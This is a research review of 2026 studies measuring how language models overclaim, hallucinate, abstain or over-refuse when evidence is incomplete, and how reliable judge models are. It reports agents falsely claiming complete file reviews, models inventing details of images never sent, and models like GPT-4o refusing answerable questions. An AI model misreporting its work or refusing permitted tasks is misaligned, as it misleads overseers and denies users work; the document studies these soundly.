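Hallucination rates also don't show how many unsupported claims a model made. In the case with no reportable facts, Llama's report contained 20 items. The scorers excluded 17 as non-factual and the other three were unsupported, so its hallucination rate was 100%. Gemini's rate was lower, at 75%, but its report contained 15 unsupported claims, so a reviewer would have had five times as many to remove.

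Das and colleagues use separate measures, not covered by these rates, for whether the report omitted anything and whether its citations are valid. In the other case, Gemini, Qwen and Llama all recovered every reportable fact, but Gemini and Qwen did better than Llama on citations. Of the 189 citations required from each model, 168 of Gemini's and 145 of Qwen's were valid.

### Which evidence counts

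In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues show how much the results depend on which evidence is permitted. They gave 14 models 222 clinical questions with relevant sections of American heart and diabetes guidelines, and asked for a short word-for-word quote with every claim. A program checked whether each quote was genuine, then a judge model decided whether the quotes supported the whole claim.

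Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. In one answer, it wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia (dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy). The quote mentioned the aspirin and the dose but not when to start. When the researchers had the judge model search the guideline sections for the missing details, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 75.6% to 92.7%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 38.5 points to 7.6.

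The lower figures matter to a nurse who wants to check a claim quickly, and the higher ones to anyone asking whether the model stayed within the guidelines. The higher figures may be too high, because the program confirmed only that the recovered passages existed, and the judge model alone decided that they filled the gap. The lower figures depend partly on the instructions. Opus 5 rose from 37.1% to 54.0% when the researchers asked for a quote that supported every point of the claim instead of a short one.

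Researchers can also be wrong about what the evidence contains. In some tests, a search system fetches passages, and the model is supposed to abstain if they don't contain the answer. Researchers often assume the answer is missing whenever the search didn't find the passages that annotators had marked as relevant. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this assumption with four search systems. Between 28% and 72% of the sets of passages assumed to lack the answer actually contained it, and the share grew as the search improved. The small model Qwen3-4B answered 62% to 67% of those questions correctly. Under the assumption, each of those correct answers would count as a failure to abstain.

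Overclaiming by AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can be measured against a record of what the agent did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a final response that reports work the agent did not do, according to its transcript. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files, including a billing service's code and a collection of mathematical proofs. Even though a file counted as touched if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those 774 runs they claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the untouched files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

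*RIGOURATE* (2026) uses another definition of overclaiming, scoring from 0 to 1 how far a scientific paper's wording exaggerates the paper's own evidence. Smyth and colleagues' 52.8%, Das and colleagues' 0.7% and a RIGOURATE score of 0.5 are therefore not comparable, even though all three measure something called "overclaiming".

### Questions that the material only partly answers

Users often ask several things in one question, and the supplied material may cover only some of them. Most tests score each question as a whole, so they can't show when a model answered two parts properly and made up the third. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scores each part separately.

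The pilot, which ran in November 2026, has five scenarios on UK immigration, international education and software tools, each with a three-part question. In one, a user asks whether they must pay the immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. Mohammadi wrote six versions of the reference material for each scenario: one for each part alone, one for parts one and two, one for parts one and three, and one for all three. Across the resulting 30 cases, the material covers 50 parts and omits 40.

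Some versions make a wrong inference tempting. For example, one includes the facts that the user must pay the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to health services as the visa holder, but omits what the payment buys. That material doesn't support the conclusion "Healthcare is free for all of you."

A judge model reads the material and gives each part one of six verdicts. For a covered part, the tested model may have answered correctly, answered but added an unsupported claim, or withheld an answer unnecessarily. For an uncovered part, it may have correctly withheld an answer or made an unsupported claim. Safety or policy refusals have their own verdict, because counting them as withholding would make a model that often refuses look careful.

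Mohammadi also sets rules for awkward cases in advance. Saying nothing about an uncovered part is as acceptable as saying "I don't know". A hedged claim still counts as a claim, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on your visa". Added claims count even if they are true, but advice counts only if it states a fact.

Mohammadi tested two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, with five answers to each case. In one condition the prompt only introduced the reference material. In the other, it had an extra sentence telling the model to answer only from that material and to say so when the material didn't cover a part. With Haiku as the judge, the rates were:

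| | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, instruction | Llama, no instruction | Llama, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts withheld unnecessarily | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

The models were able to leave gaps unfilled, so the high rates without the instruction show what they do when nobody has told them how to use the material. The rate also varied by topic. Without the instruction, Haiku filled 40% of the gaps in the scenario on family members' rights and 97% in the one on automating job applications.

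A one-sentence instruction to abstain won't always be enough. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found that instructing small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. Das and colleagues' prompt for the forensic reports contained a similar instruction, yet 41% of Llama 3.1 8B's factual claims in those reports were unsupported. In Mohammadi's pilot, the same model made unsupported claims on 6% of uncovered parts. The two percentages have different denominators, and people judged one set while a model judged the other. Still, a model can probably stay within a short package and a three-part question much more easily than within a file of 2,192 phone records.

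### When an answer strengthens its source

With the instruction in place, the models in Mohammadi's pilot rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining failures were *strengthening*, in which an answer makes a claim from the material firmer or broader. According to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but the answer to whether the user could run one was "No". "A lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" became "you need explicit consent", and a test score that most programmes require was presented as the score needed. This often happened when a model reduced a qualified statement to a yes or no.

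Strengthening is hard to spot because every element of the answer comes from the source. A reader who confirms that the source mentions bots and job sites may still miss that the answer left out the word "many", which matters to someone whose site allows bots.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish several forms of overclaiming. A claim can inflate the strength of a recommendation ("should" becomes "must"), widen the group it applies to, or turn an association into a cause. Of the 401 claims by Opus 5 that their quotes didn't fully support, 40 inflated the strength, nine widened the group and five turned an association into a cause. The other 347 added details that weren't in the quotes. Inflated strength made up a much smaller share than in Mohammadi's pilot, as one would expect when only a short quote counts as evidence and most of the missing details are elsewhere in the guideline.

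*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that most of the models tested also tended to raise the level of certainty when they only had to reword a text. Qwen3 8B, for example, paraphrased a hedged radiology finding as a definite case of the lung disease COPD. When text was rewritten repeatedly, most of the shift toward certainty in scientific text came in the first round, whereas in medical text it accumulated over successive rounds. A fault report that is automatically summarized several times could lose qualifiers such as "possibly" in the same way.

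Specific questions may help a judge notice overclaiming. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty in its checklist for summaries, such as whether the summary drops words like "may" or "suggests" and whether it presents a hypothesis as an established fact.

A test that penalises a model only for strengthening claims will reward it for weakening all of them. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found that some recent models already do this. They asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from 20 computer science papers to hold up under peer review, then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the paragraph. The original paragraphs had 0.04 per 100 words, and GPT-6-astra's revisions had 0.94. When the researchers asked only for polishing, the figure was 0.03. Two doctoral students checked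 60 such qualifications against the full papers, all taken from revisions that three models had made to meet a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong.

Judge models seem to give higher scores to heavily qualified writing. When Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications, two AI reviewers' overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 points out of ten, though some of that drop may be due to lost content. Four human readers found GPT-6-astra's heavily qualified revisions harder to read than its polished ones. A sound test should therefore count unnecessary hedges as well as missing ones.

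### How far a judge model can be trusted

Most of these verdicts come from a judge model, so the rates depend on the judge as well as the answers. Mohammadi rescored the answers with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model than Haiku.

| Answers | Added claims, Haiku judging | Added claims, Sonnet judging | Handled correctly, Haiku judging | Handled correctly, Sonnet judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no instruction | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
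| Llama, no instruction | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Haiku, instruction | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Llama, instruction | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

With Haiku as the judge and no instruction, Haiku beat Llama by 0.10 on the share of parts handled correctly (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19). With Sonnet as the judge, the difference was −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.08), which doesn't separate the two models. Haiku may have graded its own answers too generously, since changing the judge affected their scores most. But it also graded Llama's answers leniently, and the two models write differently, so the pilot can't show how much of Haiku's lead came from a bias towards its own answers. The near-perfect scores with the instruction also look less impressive because Sonnet found added claims in 17% and 19% of covered parts.

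Mohammadi also labelled samples by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts (kappa 0.89) before the rubric had a verdict for added claims, and on 18 of 30 (0.45) after it included one. Mohammadi then wrote clearer rules and, on a third sample, agreed with Haiku on 20 of 30 parts (0.52) and with Sonnet on 22 of 30 (0.61).

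The hand labels had errors too. Mohammadi attributed five of the 12 disagreements in the second sample to the author's own mistakes, three to the judge's and four to borderline cases. Both the author and the judge could easily tell whether a part had an answer, but they struggled to tell a faithful answer from a slightly strengthened one, which is the most important distinction in a test of overclaiming.

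Liao and colleagues found the same weakness in a judge model that labeled claims in research papers using a sheet of each paper's results. Two doctoral students checked a sample of its labels. Both students agreed with nine of the 12 "supported" labels but with none of the 12 "overstated or contradicted" ones, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's labels. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a related bias in fact-checking, where judge models use the verdicts "not enough information" and "conflicting" too rarely, even when the instructions offer them.

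A judge model can agree with experts on most criteria and still miss many of the ones an answer fails to meet. In *MAM-AI*, a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, Ren (2026) compared judge models with physicians who had marked whether answers met certain criteria. Where the physicians agreed with one another, a trivial judge that always replied "met" matched them 85.2% of the time, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the judge Ren chose, matched them 81.6%. But gpt-oss-120b was the better judge because it recognised 67.9% of the unmet criteria, while the trivial judge recognised none. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that raw agreement makes judges look more reliable than agreement corrected for chance does, and that the ranking of judges changes from one benchmark to another.

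Judge models do better with coarser verdicts. Zhang and colleagues asked their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only how much of a claim the quotes supported. On 70 claims, its kappa with two human annotators, both co-authors of the paper, was 0.86 and 0.81. But a stricter judge, Grok 4.3, lowered every model's share of quoted claims rated fully supported, from 76.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.5% to 53.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The top five models stayed in the same order. Rankings may therefore hold under a different judge when the gaps between models are wide enough, but the percentages depend on the judge.

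A single judge's scores also vary from run to run. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its judge's scoring ten times on 200 examples per task. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the full range of scores, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

### Scores that punish caution or length

RAGAS, a toolkit for scoring answers based on retrieved text, includes a metric called faithfulness. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives its formula as the number of claims in the answer that the context supports, divided by the total number of claims in the answer. This formula can lower the score of a correct answer that admits the context is incomplete. Suppose a model makes three correct statements about a pump log and adds, "I don't have information on why the pressure fell." If the scorer counts the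 admission as a fourth claim, which the log doesn't support, faithfulness drops from 1 to 0.75.

Mohammadi judged five of 20 hand-labelled answers free of unsupported claims, but RAGAS scored all 20 below 1, and no cut-off separated those five from the rest. RAGAS had counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Mohammadi doesn't consider this a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its context. But a developer who chose models by this score would favour those whose answers never state that information is missing. Ren had a similar problem with gpt-oss-120b, which labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations and so failed the checks for that task.

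Length also distorts scores, most obviously when one unsupported claim makes a whole answer count as a failure. If each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims fails 40% of the time and one with 40 claims fails 87% of the time. Scoring each claim separately avoids this problem, but longer claims still contain more that needs support. Among the claims for which Opus 5 gave quotes in Zhang and colleagues' study, the quotes fully supported 59.3% of those under 25 words and 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. GPT-5.4 scored higher in every length band, with 81.0% for the shortest claims and 72.1% for the longest, so length doesn't fully explain the difference between the two models.

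In Ren's study, three models answered 2,989 questions under three prompts, with relevant guideline passages supplied. A specialised detector, Lynx-70B, flagged suspect answers, and GPT-5 sorted these into real hallucinations (contradictions and unsupported additions) and false alarms, such as omissions. To account for hallucinations Lynx missed, Ren also had GPT-5 check 50 unflagged answers for each combination of model and prompt, then extrapolated the result to the remaining unflagged answers. Ren calls this the "calibrated" estimate, using the word in a different sense from calibrated confidence.

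For Qwen3.5-397B under one prompt, the rate among all answers was 0.97% by the sorted count, the lowest in the study, and 96.0% by the calibrated estimate, the highest. Ren attributes this to Qwen writing the longest answers. GPT-5 compared the answers with only three passages and counted sound medical detail from outside them as unsupported, so the estimate rose with length.

That is a good reason to distrust the 96.0%, but the 0.97% isn't reliable either. It can include only answers that Lynx flagged, and GPT-5 evidently flagged nearly all of the 50 that Lynx had passed. Ren's definition of a hallucination includes any clinical claim that the context doesn't support, so many of GPT-5's flags may have been correct under the study's own rule. The two figures differ so much largely because Lynx and GPT-5 treated true claims that weren't in the context differently.

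### What a sound report states

A rate of unsupported claims means little without the scoring rules. For the pump, a sound report would state whether the scorers accepted only the event log as evidence or also the manual, and whether the model was told of that limit. It would give the rule for splitting sentences into claims, and the number of claims as well as the percentages. It would also state whether "possibly a clogged strainer" counted as a claim, as a claim excused by its hedge, or as neither. Finally, it would explain how the scorers treated a correct fact about cavitation that appears in no supplied document, and a plain "the log doesn't show why".

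The report should name the judge model and give its agreement with blind human labels separately for each verdict, since a judge can have high overall agreement and still fail to recognise strengthening. Mohammadi advises repeating that check whenever the rubric or the judge changes, and reporting results under more than one judge. The judges should preferably come from different developers (both of Mohammadi's came from Anthropic), because a second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For this reason, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as part of their reliability. If two judges disagree about which model overclaims more, the report should say that the comparison is inconclusive.

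## What do models do when the record, image or document they need is missing?

Models usually answer anyway. To test this, researchers remove something the answer depends on, such as half of a patient's message, part of an X-ray or the passage that settles a question. They check whether the model abstains, changes its answer or lowers its confidence. Results range from no abstentions to abstention on every question, sometimes for the same model. Much of this variation depends on whether the prompt reveals that something is missing and whether the remaining material points to a wrong answer.

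### Medical questions with a piece missing

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams (the MedMCQA collection) and asked for an answer and a confidence score. They then removed the right option from every list and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place, so that choosing this option was the only correct response. The August 2026 results, in percent, were:

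| Model | Right, full list | Confidence, full list | Abstained, right option removed | Confidence, right option removed | Wrong and over 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8 | 80.9 | 19.2 | 69.1 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 90.9 | 38.2 | 86.3 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6 | 90.1 | 36.8 | 87.1 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0 | 90.8 | 15.6 | 97.0 | 82.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 98.7 | 23.8 | 99.8 | 76.0 |

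Every model chose a wrong answer more often than it abstained. GPT-5 abstained only half as often as GPT-4o, but its average confidence fell by 12 points. About 23% of its wrong answers came with more than 80% confidence, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o looks safer from the chosen options alone, but a reader who also considers confidence might prefer GPT-5. The Llama row needs caution because the paper elsewhere gives that model's share of wrong answers as 79.8%, which is less than the share it counts as both wrong and confident.

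The questions kept all their clinical details and were missing only the correct option, although the paper's title refers to missing clinical information. A model able to identify the correct answer could detect that it wasn't listed, but "insufficient information" doesn't quite describe that problem, so some of the failures may reflect the wording of the option.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also left the lists intact and added warnings that details might be missing. The strongest warning told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. Confidence barely changed, which they interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But nothing was missing and accuracy stayed about the same, so steady confidence was reasonable. The fault was that every model except GPT-5 was already overconfident before the warnings were added.

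Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed actual details and used newer models, all at high reasoning settings. One test took 50 health conversations from a collection called HealthBench and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good reply would point out the gap, qualify its advice or ask a question. The other used 300 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA) and removed either the right option or the description of the patient. Each list gained an option that described the problem, and the prompt said that such an option might be correct. The July 2026 figures give the percentage of replies that committed to an answer regardless:

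| Model | Message cut short | Right option removed | Patient description removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 15.7 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 14.3 | 17.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 21 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 7.7 | 12.7 |

Opus 4.8 did best in conversation and worst on the exam questions, so a model's score on one kind of gap does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. There were only 50 conversations, so the differences between models ranked next to each other are uncertain.

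The conversation figures come from judge models made by the other three developers. When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, its measured failure rate fell from 30% to 14%. On a sample of 50 replies, the four judge models accepted between 66% and 84% as suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. The true failure rate in conversation may therefore be well above the one in the table.

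Some of the cuts were also faulty. Afrasyab checked the 33 distinct messages behind that sample and found that 14 were still answerable and seven asked for rewriting or administrative help. A similar problem invalidated a test on MedMCQA, where the models answered 86% to 92% of questions with the clinical context removed. The one sentence left in these short questions is often enough to answer them, so answering did not show that a model had failed.

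Removing the right option from MedMCQA questions worked better and allows a rough comparison with the older models. The four newer models chose a wrong answer in 25% to 41% of cases, compared with more than 60% for all five models in the August study. Part of the improvement is probably due to the newer models, but Afrasyab's prompt also warned that the answer might not be listed, and the extra option described the problem accurately.

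### Covering the part of an X-ray that matters

An image allows a finer test, because researchers can hide the evidence and leave everything else in place. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this in June 2026 with eight open systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For 452 of the questions, a radiologist had marked the region that showed the finding. The researchers blacked out that region, then a region of the same size elsewhere, and counted how many correct answers changed. Three of the systems that responded to the image gave these results, in percent:

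| Model | Changed, finding covered | Changed, other region covered | Confidence in answers that changed | Confidence in answers that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 29.8 | 9.6 | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 33.5 | 15.3 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 17.5 | 13.5 | 82.3 | 93.5 |

The confidence columns compare answers that changed when the finding disappeared with answers that stayed the same. Confidence here is the probability the model assigned to its "yes" or "no", not a figure it stated. It was lower in every case for the answers that changed, though ideally it would be higher when an answer depends on the visible finding. The researchers ran no significance test on the difference, which may simply be because an answer that was nearly a toss-up has a lower probability and also flips more easily when any part of the image changes. Even so, high confidence can't be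 taken as a sign that the model relied on the marked region.

An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence. Two radiologists read 100 of the positive cases with the same masks and changed only 38% and 13% of their own correct answers, since an X-ray often shows signs of disease outside the marked box. Replacing the whole image with another patient's X-ray showing the opposite finding is a stronger test. In that test, the three models in the table kept 46% to 52% of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

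Much of this did not show in overall accuracy. MedGemma 27B, a text-only model, answered 55.3% of the questions correctly without the X-rays, a higher score than two of the systems that received them. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes.

Gemma 4 declined to answer less often when the loss of the image was less obvious. With no image attached, it declined all 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present. With a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray, it declined 1,599, usually explaining that "there is no chest". With random noise, it declined 840. When a black rectangle covered the finding, few of its answers turned into refusals. Even with no image, Qwen3-VL repeated 64% of the correct answers it had given with the X-ray.

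### Describing images that were never sent

Many leading models describe images they were never given. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as the type of fracture in a chest X-ray, and sent them with no image and no further instructions. They counted a "mirage" whenever a model described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. In March 2026, the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions like those commonly used in benchmarks raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

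The models invented details such as number plates and expiry dates. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without attaching them, it reported disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photo failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis and no sign that the model had not received the photo.

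Test scores would not reveal the fault, because four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six standard benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On a held-out test, it beat the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

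Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training leaves this gap. Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the right answer. If *Q* is the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer, the best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that reads it, by exactly

H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

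where H is the average uncertainty about the answer given what follows the bar. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 95% of the time, and the image always settles it. A model that reads the image can reach a loss of 0. One that ignores the image and always gives "yes" a 95% probability has a loss of about 0.20, compared with 0.69 if the answers were evenly split. The more predictable the answers are from the questions, the less a model gains from looking.

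The other reason is that ordinary training data contain no questions with absent or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises any reply to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had been shown the most likely image. This is an assumption, but it would explain the excess of disease in the models' answers, since medical images tend to be included in training data because they show something noteworthy.

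To fix this, they added the missing examples to the training. They first trained models to match questions with the right images. They then showed each question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The correct response to the last three was to decline. On 1,000 held-out questions in October 2026, the mirage rates of ten open models fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Blank images no longer caused any mirages. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's scan, where only the details reveal the mix-up. Training on general examples of refusal did not produce the improvement.

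### Documents that cannot support an answer

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to several kinds of flawed evidence, including missing information. The researchers started with 100 questions that leading models could answer from a single passage and another 100 that required several documents. Language models then edited the questions or texts to introduce one of six flaws, and the researchers kept only the edits that every checking model approved. A company's revenue might appear as both $10 million and $12 million, the name of its chief executive might be removed, or a question might ask for a city's average income when the text gave only two salaries. The other flaws were ambiguity, a false premise in the question and a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. Questions with mild flaws could still be answered, but when the flaws were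 more severe, the model had to refuse and give the correct reason.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest of more than 30 models on the 1,600 single-passage items, giving the correct refusal 73.0% of the time. On the 1,506 multi-document items, its rate was 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. These figures understate how often the models detected a problem, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure. Models often gave missing information as the reason when the flaw was something else.

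Muhamed and colleagues also asked the models for confidence levels on the single-passage items. The models gave more than 73% of their predictions maximum confidence, although only 40% to 69% were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best calibrated, yet its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 29 points. Models were worse calibrated when they answered than when they refused, and answers are the replies most likely to mislead someone.

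Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of extra thinking improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that on AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues that covers many datasets, training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in the fields that the training covered. This is consistent with the incentive to guess when answers are graded only as right or wrong. The paper also cites experiments by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which models silently assumed a value for an omitted detail 41.1% of the time.

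The evidence on model size is mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models gained little, and Muhamed and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't improve refusal. But in Muhamed and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1's refusal accuracy tripled between 8 and 70 billion parameters, while Qwen 1.5 stayed below 17% at every size. Larger models may also fail differently from smaller ones. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which large models tended to answer wrongly when the supplied text was insufficient, while small ones abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient.

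The original results of both tests predate the models of 2026. The closest newer evidence is Afrasyab's exam test, in which four reasoning models abstained on 78% to 91% of questions with the patient description removed. Those models can evidently decline when the prompt offers that choice, so the 2025 findings look less like a fixed limit of reasoning models. But the questions and instructions differ too much between the tests to measure progress since 2025.

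### Announced, hidden and misleading gaps

The pump operator's log could be missing in several ways. The operator could tell the model there is no log and ask it to say so if it can't tell the cause. The log could fail to upload without the operator or the model noticing. Or the operator could attach the wrong log, perhaps last month's, which describes a real trip with a different cause.

Models handle a gap most easily when it is announced. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave three older models 100 questions with no supporting text and counted any answer as a failure. By default, none of the models abstained. When instructed to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did so on all 100 questions and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. Adding one sentence had a similar effect in Mohammadi's pilot on partly covered questions.

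Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 answered image questions more accurately when they left out the image without saying so than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. They suggest that the model behaves more conservatively when it is told to guess, though the experiment doesn't reveal the mechanism. When an image is missing without notice, nothing prompts the model to be cautious or warns the user that it is guessing.

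Misleading material is harder to handle because it supplies something that looks like an answer, and in Setiawan's tests an instruction to abstain failed against it. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why by separating two ways a text can mislead. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The same wrong answer could come from a true text that gives the figure for 2016 or from a false text that presents the 2016 figure as the one for 2015.

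Researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters in October 2026, on 959 multiple-choice questions that always included an option to abstain. To isolate the effect of the text provided with the questions, they mainly looked at questions that a model had answered correctly without any text. They then repeated the test and told the models to use only text that applied to the question, not to correct that text from memory, and to abstain if applicable text was missing or conflicting.

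| Text supplied | Response | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, wrong scope | Correct | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| True, wrong scope | The suggested wrong answer | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| True, wrong scope | Abstained | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| False | The suggested wrong answer | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| Correct | Correct | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Correct and false together | Abstained | 1.7% | 44.5% |

The instruction to stay within the evidence helped considerably when the text had the wrong scope, because a careful reader could see that the dates didn't match. It hardly helped when the text was false, because nothing in the text revealed the error and a model that obeyed would choose the false answer. Such an instruction protects against gaps in the evidence but not against false evidence, such as a log from a failed pressure sensor. Only another source can help with false evidence, and even then the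 order of the texts mattered. With no instruction, the models chose the false answer 3.9% of the time when the correct text came first and 38.1% of the time when the false text came first.

Models also missed visible mismatches. When Wang and colleagues asked separately whether a text with the wrong scope applied to the question, the models recognised the problem only 62.4% of the time. Even when a model had recognised it, the same text led it to the wrong answer in 20.3% of cases. A model can have the information it needs to abstain and still answer, as Nguyen and colleagues also found with unanswerable questions. The averages include one outlier, OLMo 2 13B, which chose the suggested answer 72.8% of the time with such texts, while the other five models averaged 20.6%.

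An earlier answer in the conversation can mislead a model just as a document can. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier reply from the assistant reduced abstention on neutral evidence by 31.9 points for a Gemma model and 6.7 for gpt-oss. An insistent user instead raised gpt-oss's abstention by 41.3 points. But that user had asked the model to confirm a claim, and replying that it couldn't counted as abstaining, so the pressure itself may not have caused the rise.

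### Refusing questions that have an answer

Every method that makes a model abstain more often risks making it abstain when it should answer. GPT-4o was the extreme case in RefusalBench. It answered only 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Across models, the two error rates were negatively correlated (−0.78). The answerable questions all contained a mild flaw that a competent reader could resolve, so 60% overstates how often GPT-4o would refuse an ordinary question. Still, the result shows that a model can have a low rate of unsupported answers because it refuses indiscriminately.

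Training also causes unnecessary refusals. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, four training runs of one model that differed only in their random starting point produced models that declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions with valid images. A developer who ran the training once could get either result. An instruction can cause fewer unnecessary refusals, and in Mohammadi's pilot it caused at most a few.

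How cautious a model should be depends on the setting. If it wrongly declines to diagnose the pump from a complete log, the operator loses some time and can call the electrician, whereas an invented cause may lead the operator to restart a failing machine. But if a model needlessly refuses to read a quarter of valid scans, a clinician may stop using it or stop taking its refusals seriously.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct, misled and abstaining responses together. Their instruction halved the rate at which texts with the wrong scope misled the models, but it also cut correct answers from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models had known those answers from memory, which the instruction prohibited them from using. Not answering from memory is the right behaviour for an operator who needs to know what the log contains. Someone who wanted the minimum wage in 2015 would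 usually have been better off without the instruction, but could not have told which answers came from the wrong year.

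## Do models reject engineering problems that have no valid answer?

A request can include every necessary figure and still have no valid answer. Suppose an engineer asks for the stresses left in a steel disk after a test at 21,090 rpm. The disk would burst at 20,881 rpm, so those stresses don't exist.

Some recent models reject nearly every request that exceeds a known mechanical limit. Others calculate the limit and answer anyway, sometimes after writing that the request exceeds it. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested whether models accept impossible requests because they can't calculate the limit or for some other reason, using 4,860 calls to 12 models in October 2026.

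### A beam past collapse and a disk past burst

One of the two problems concerns a two-span steel beam whose middle support has sunk slightly. A *load factor* multiplies the loads on the beam. As the factor rises, the steel yields at one cross-section after another, and each yielded section turns like a hinge. Once enough hinges form, the beam collapses, so it can't be at rest under any higher load. The other problem concerns a turbine disk that yields from the centre outwards as it spins faster and bursts when the yielded zone reaches the rim.

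Two solvers with different algorithms computed each limit, *c*. Yang and Wang then generated problems whose stated load factor or speed, *d*, was a chosen distance from the limit. They call this distance the signed margin:

*m* = *d*/*c* − 1

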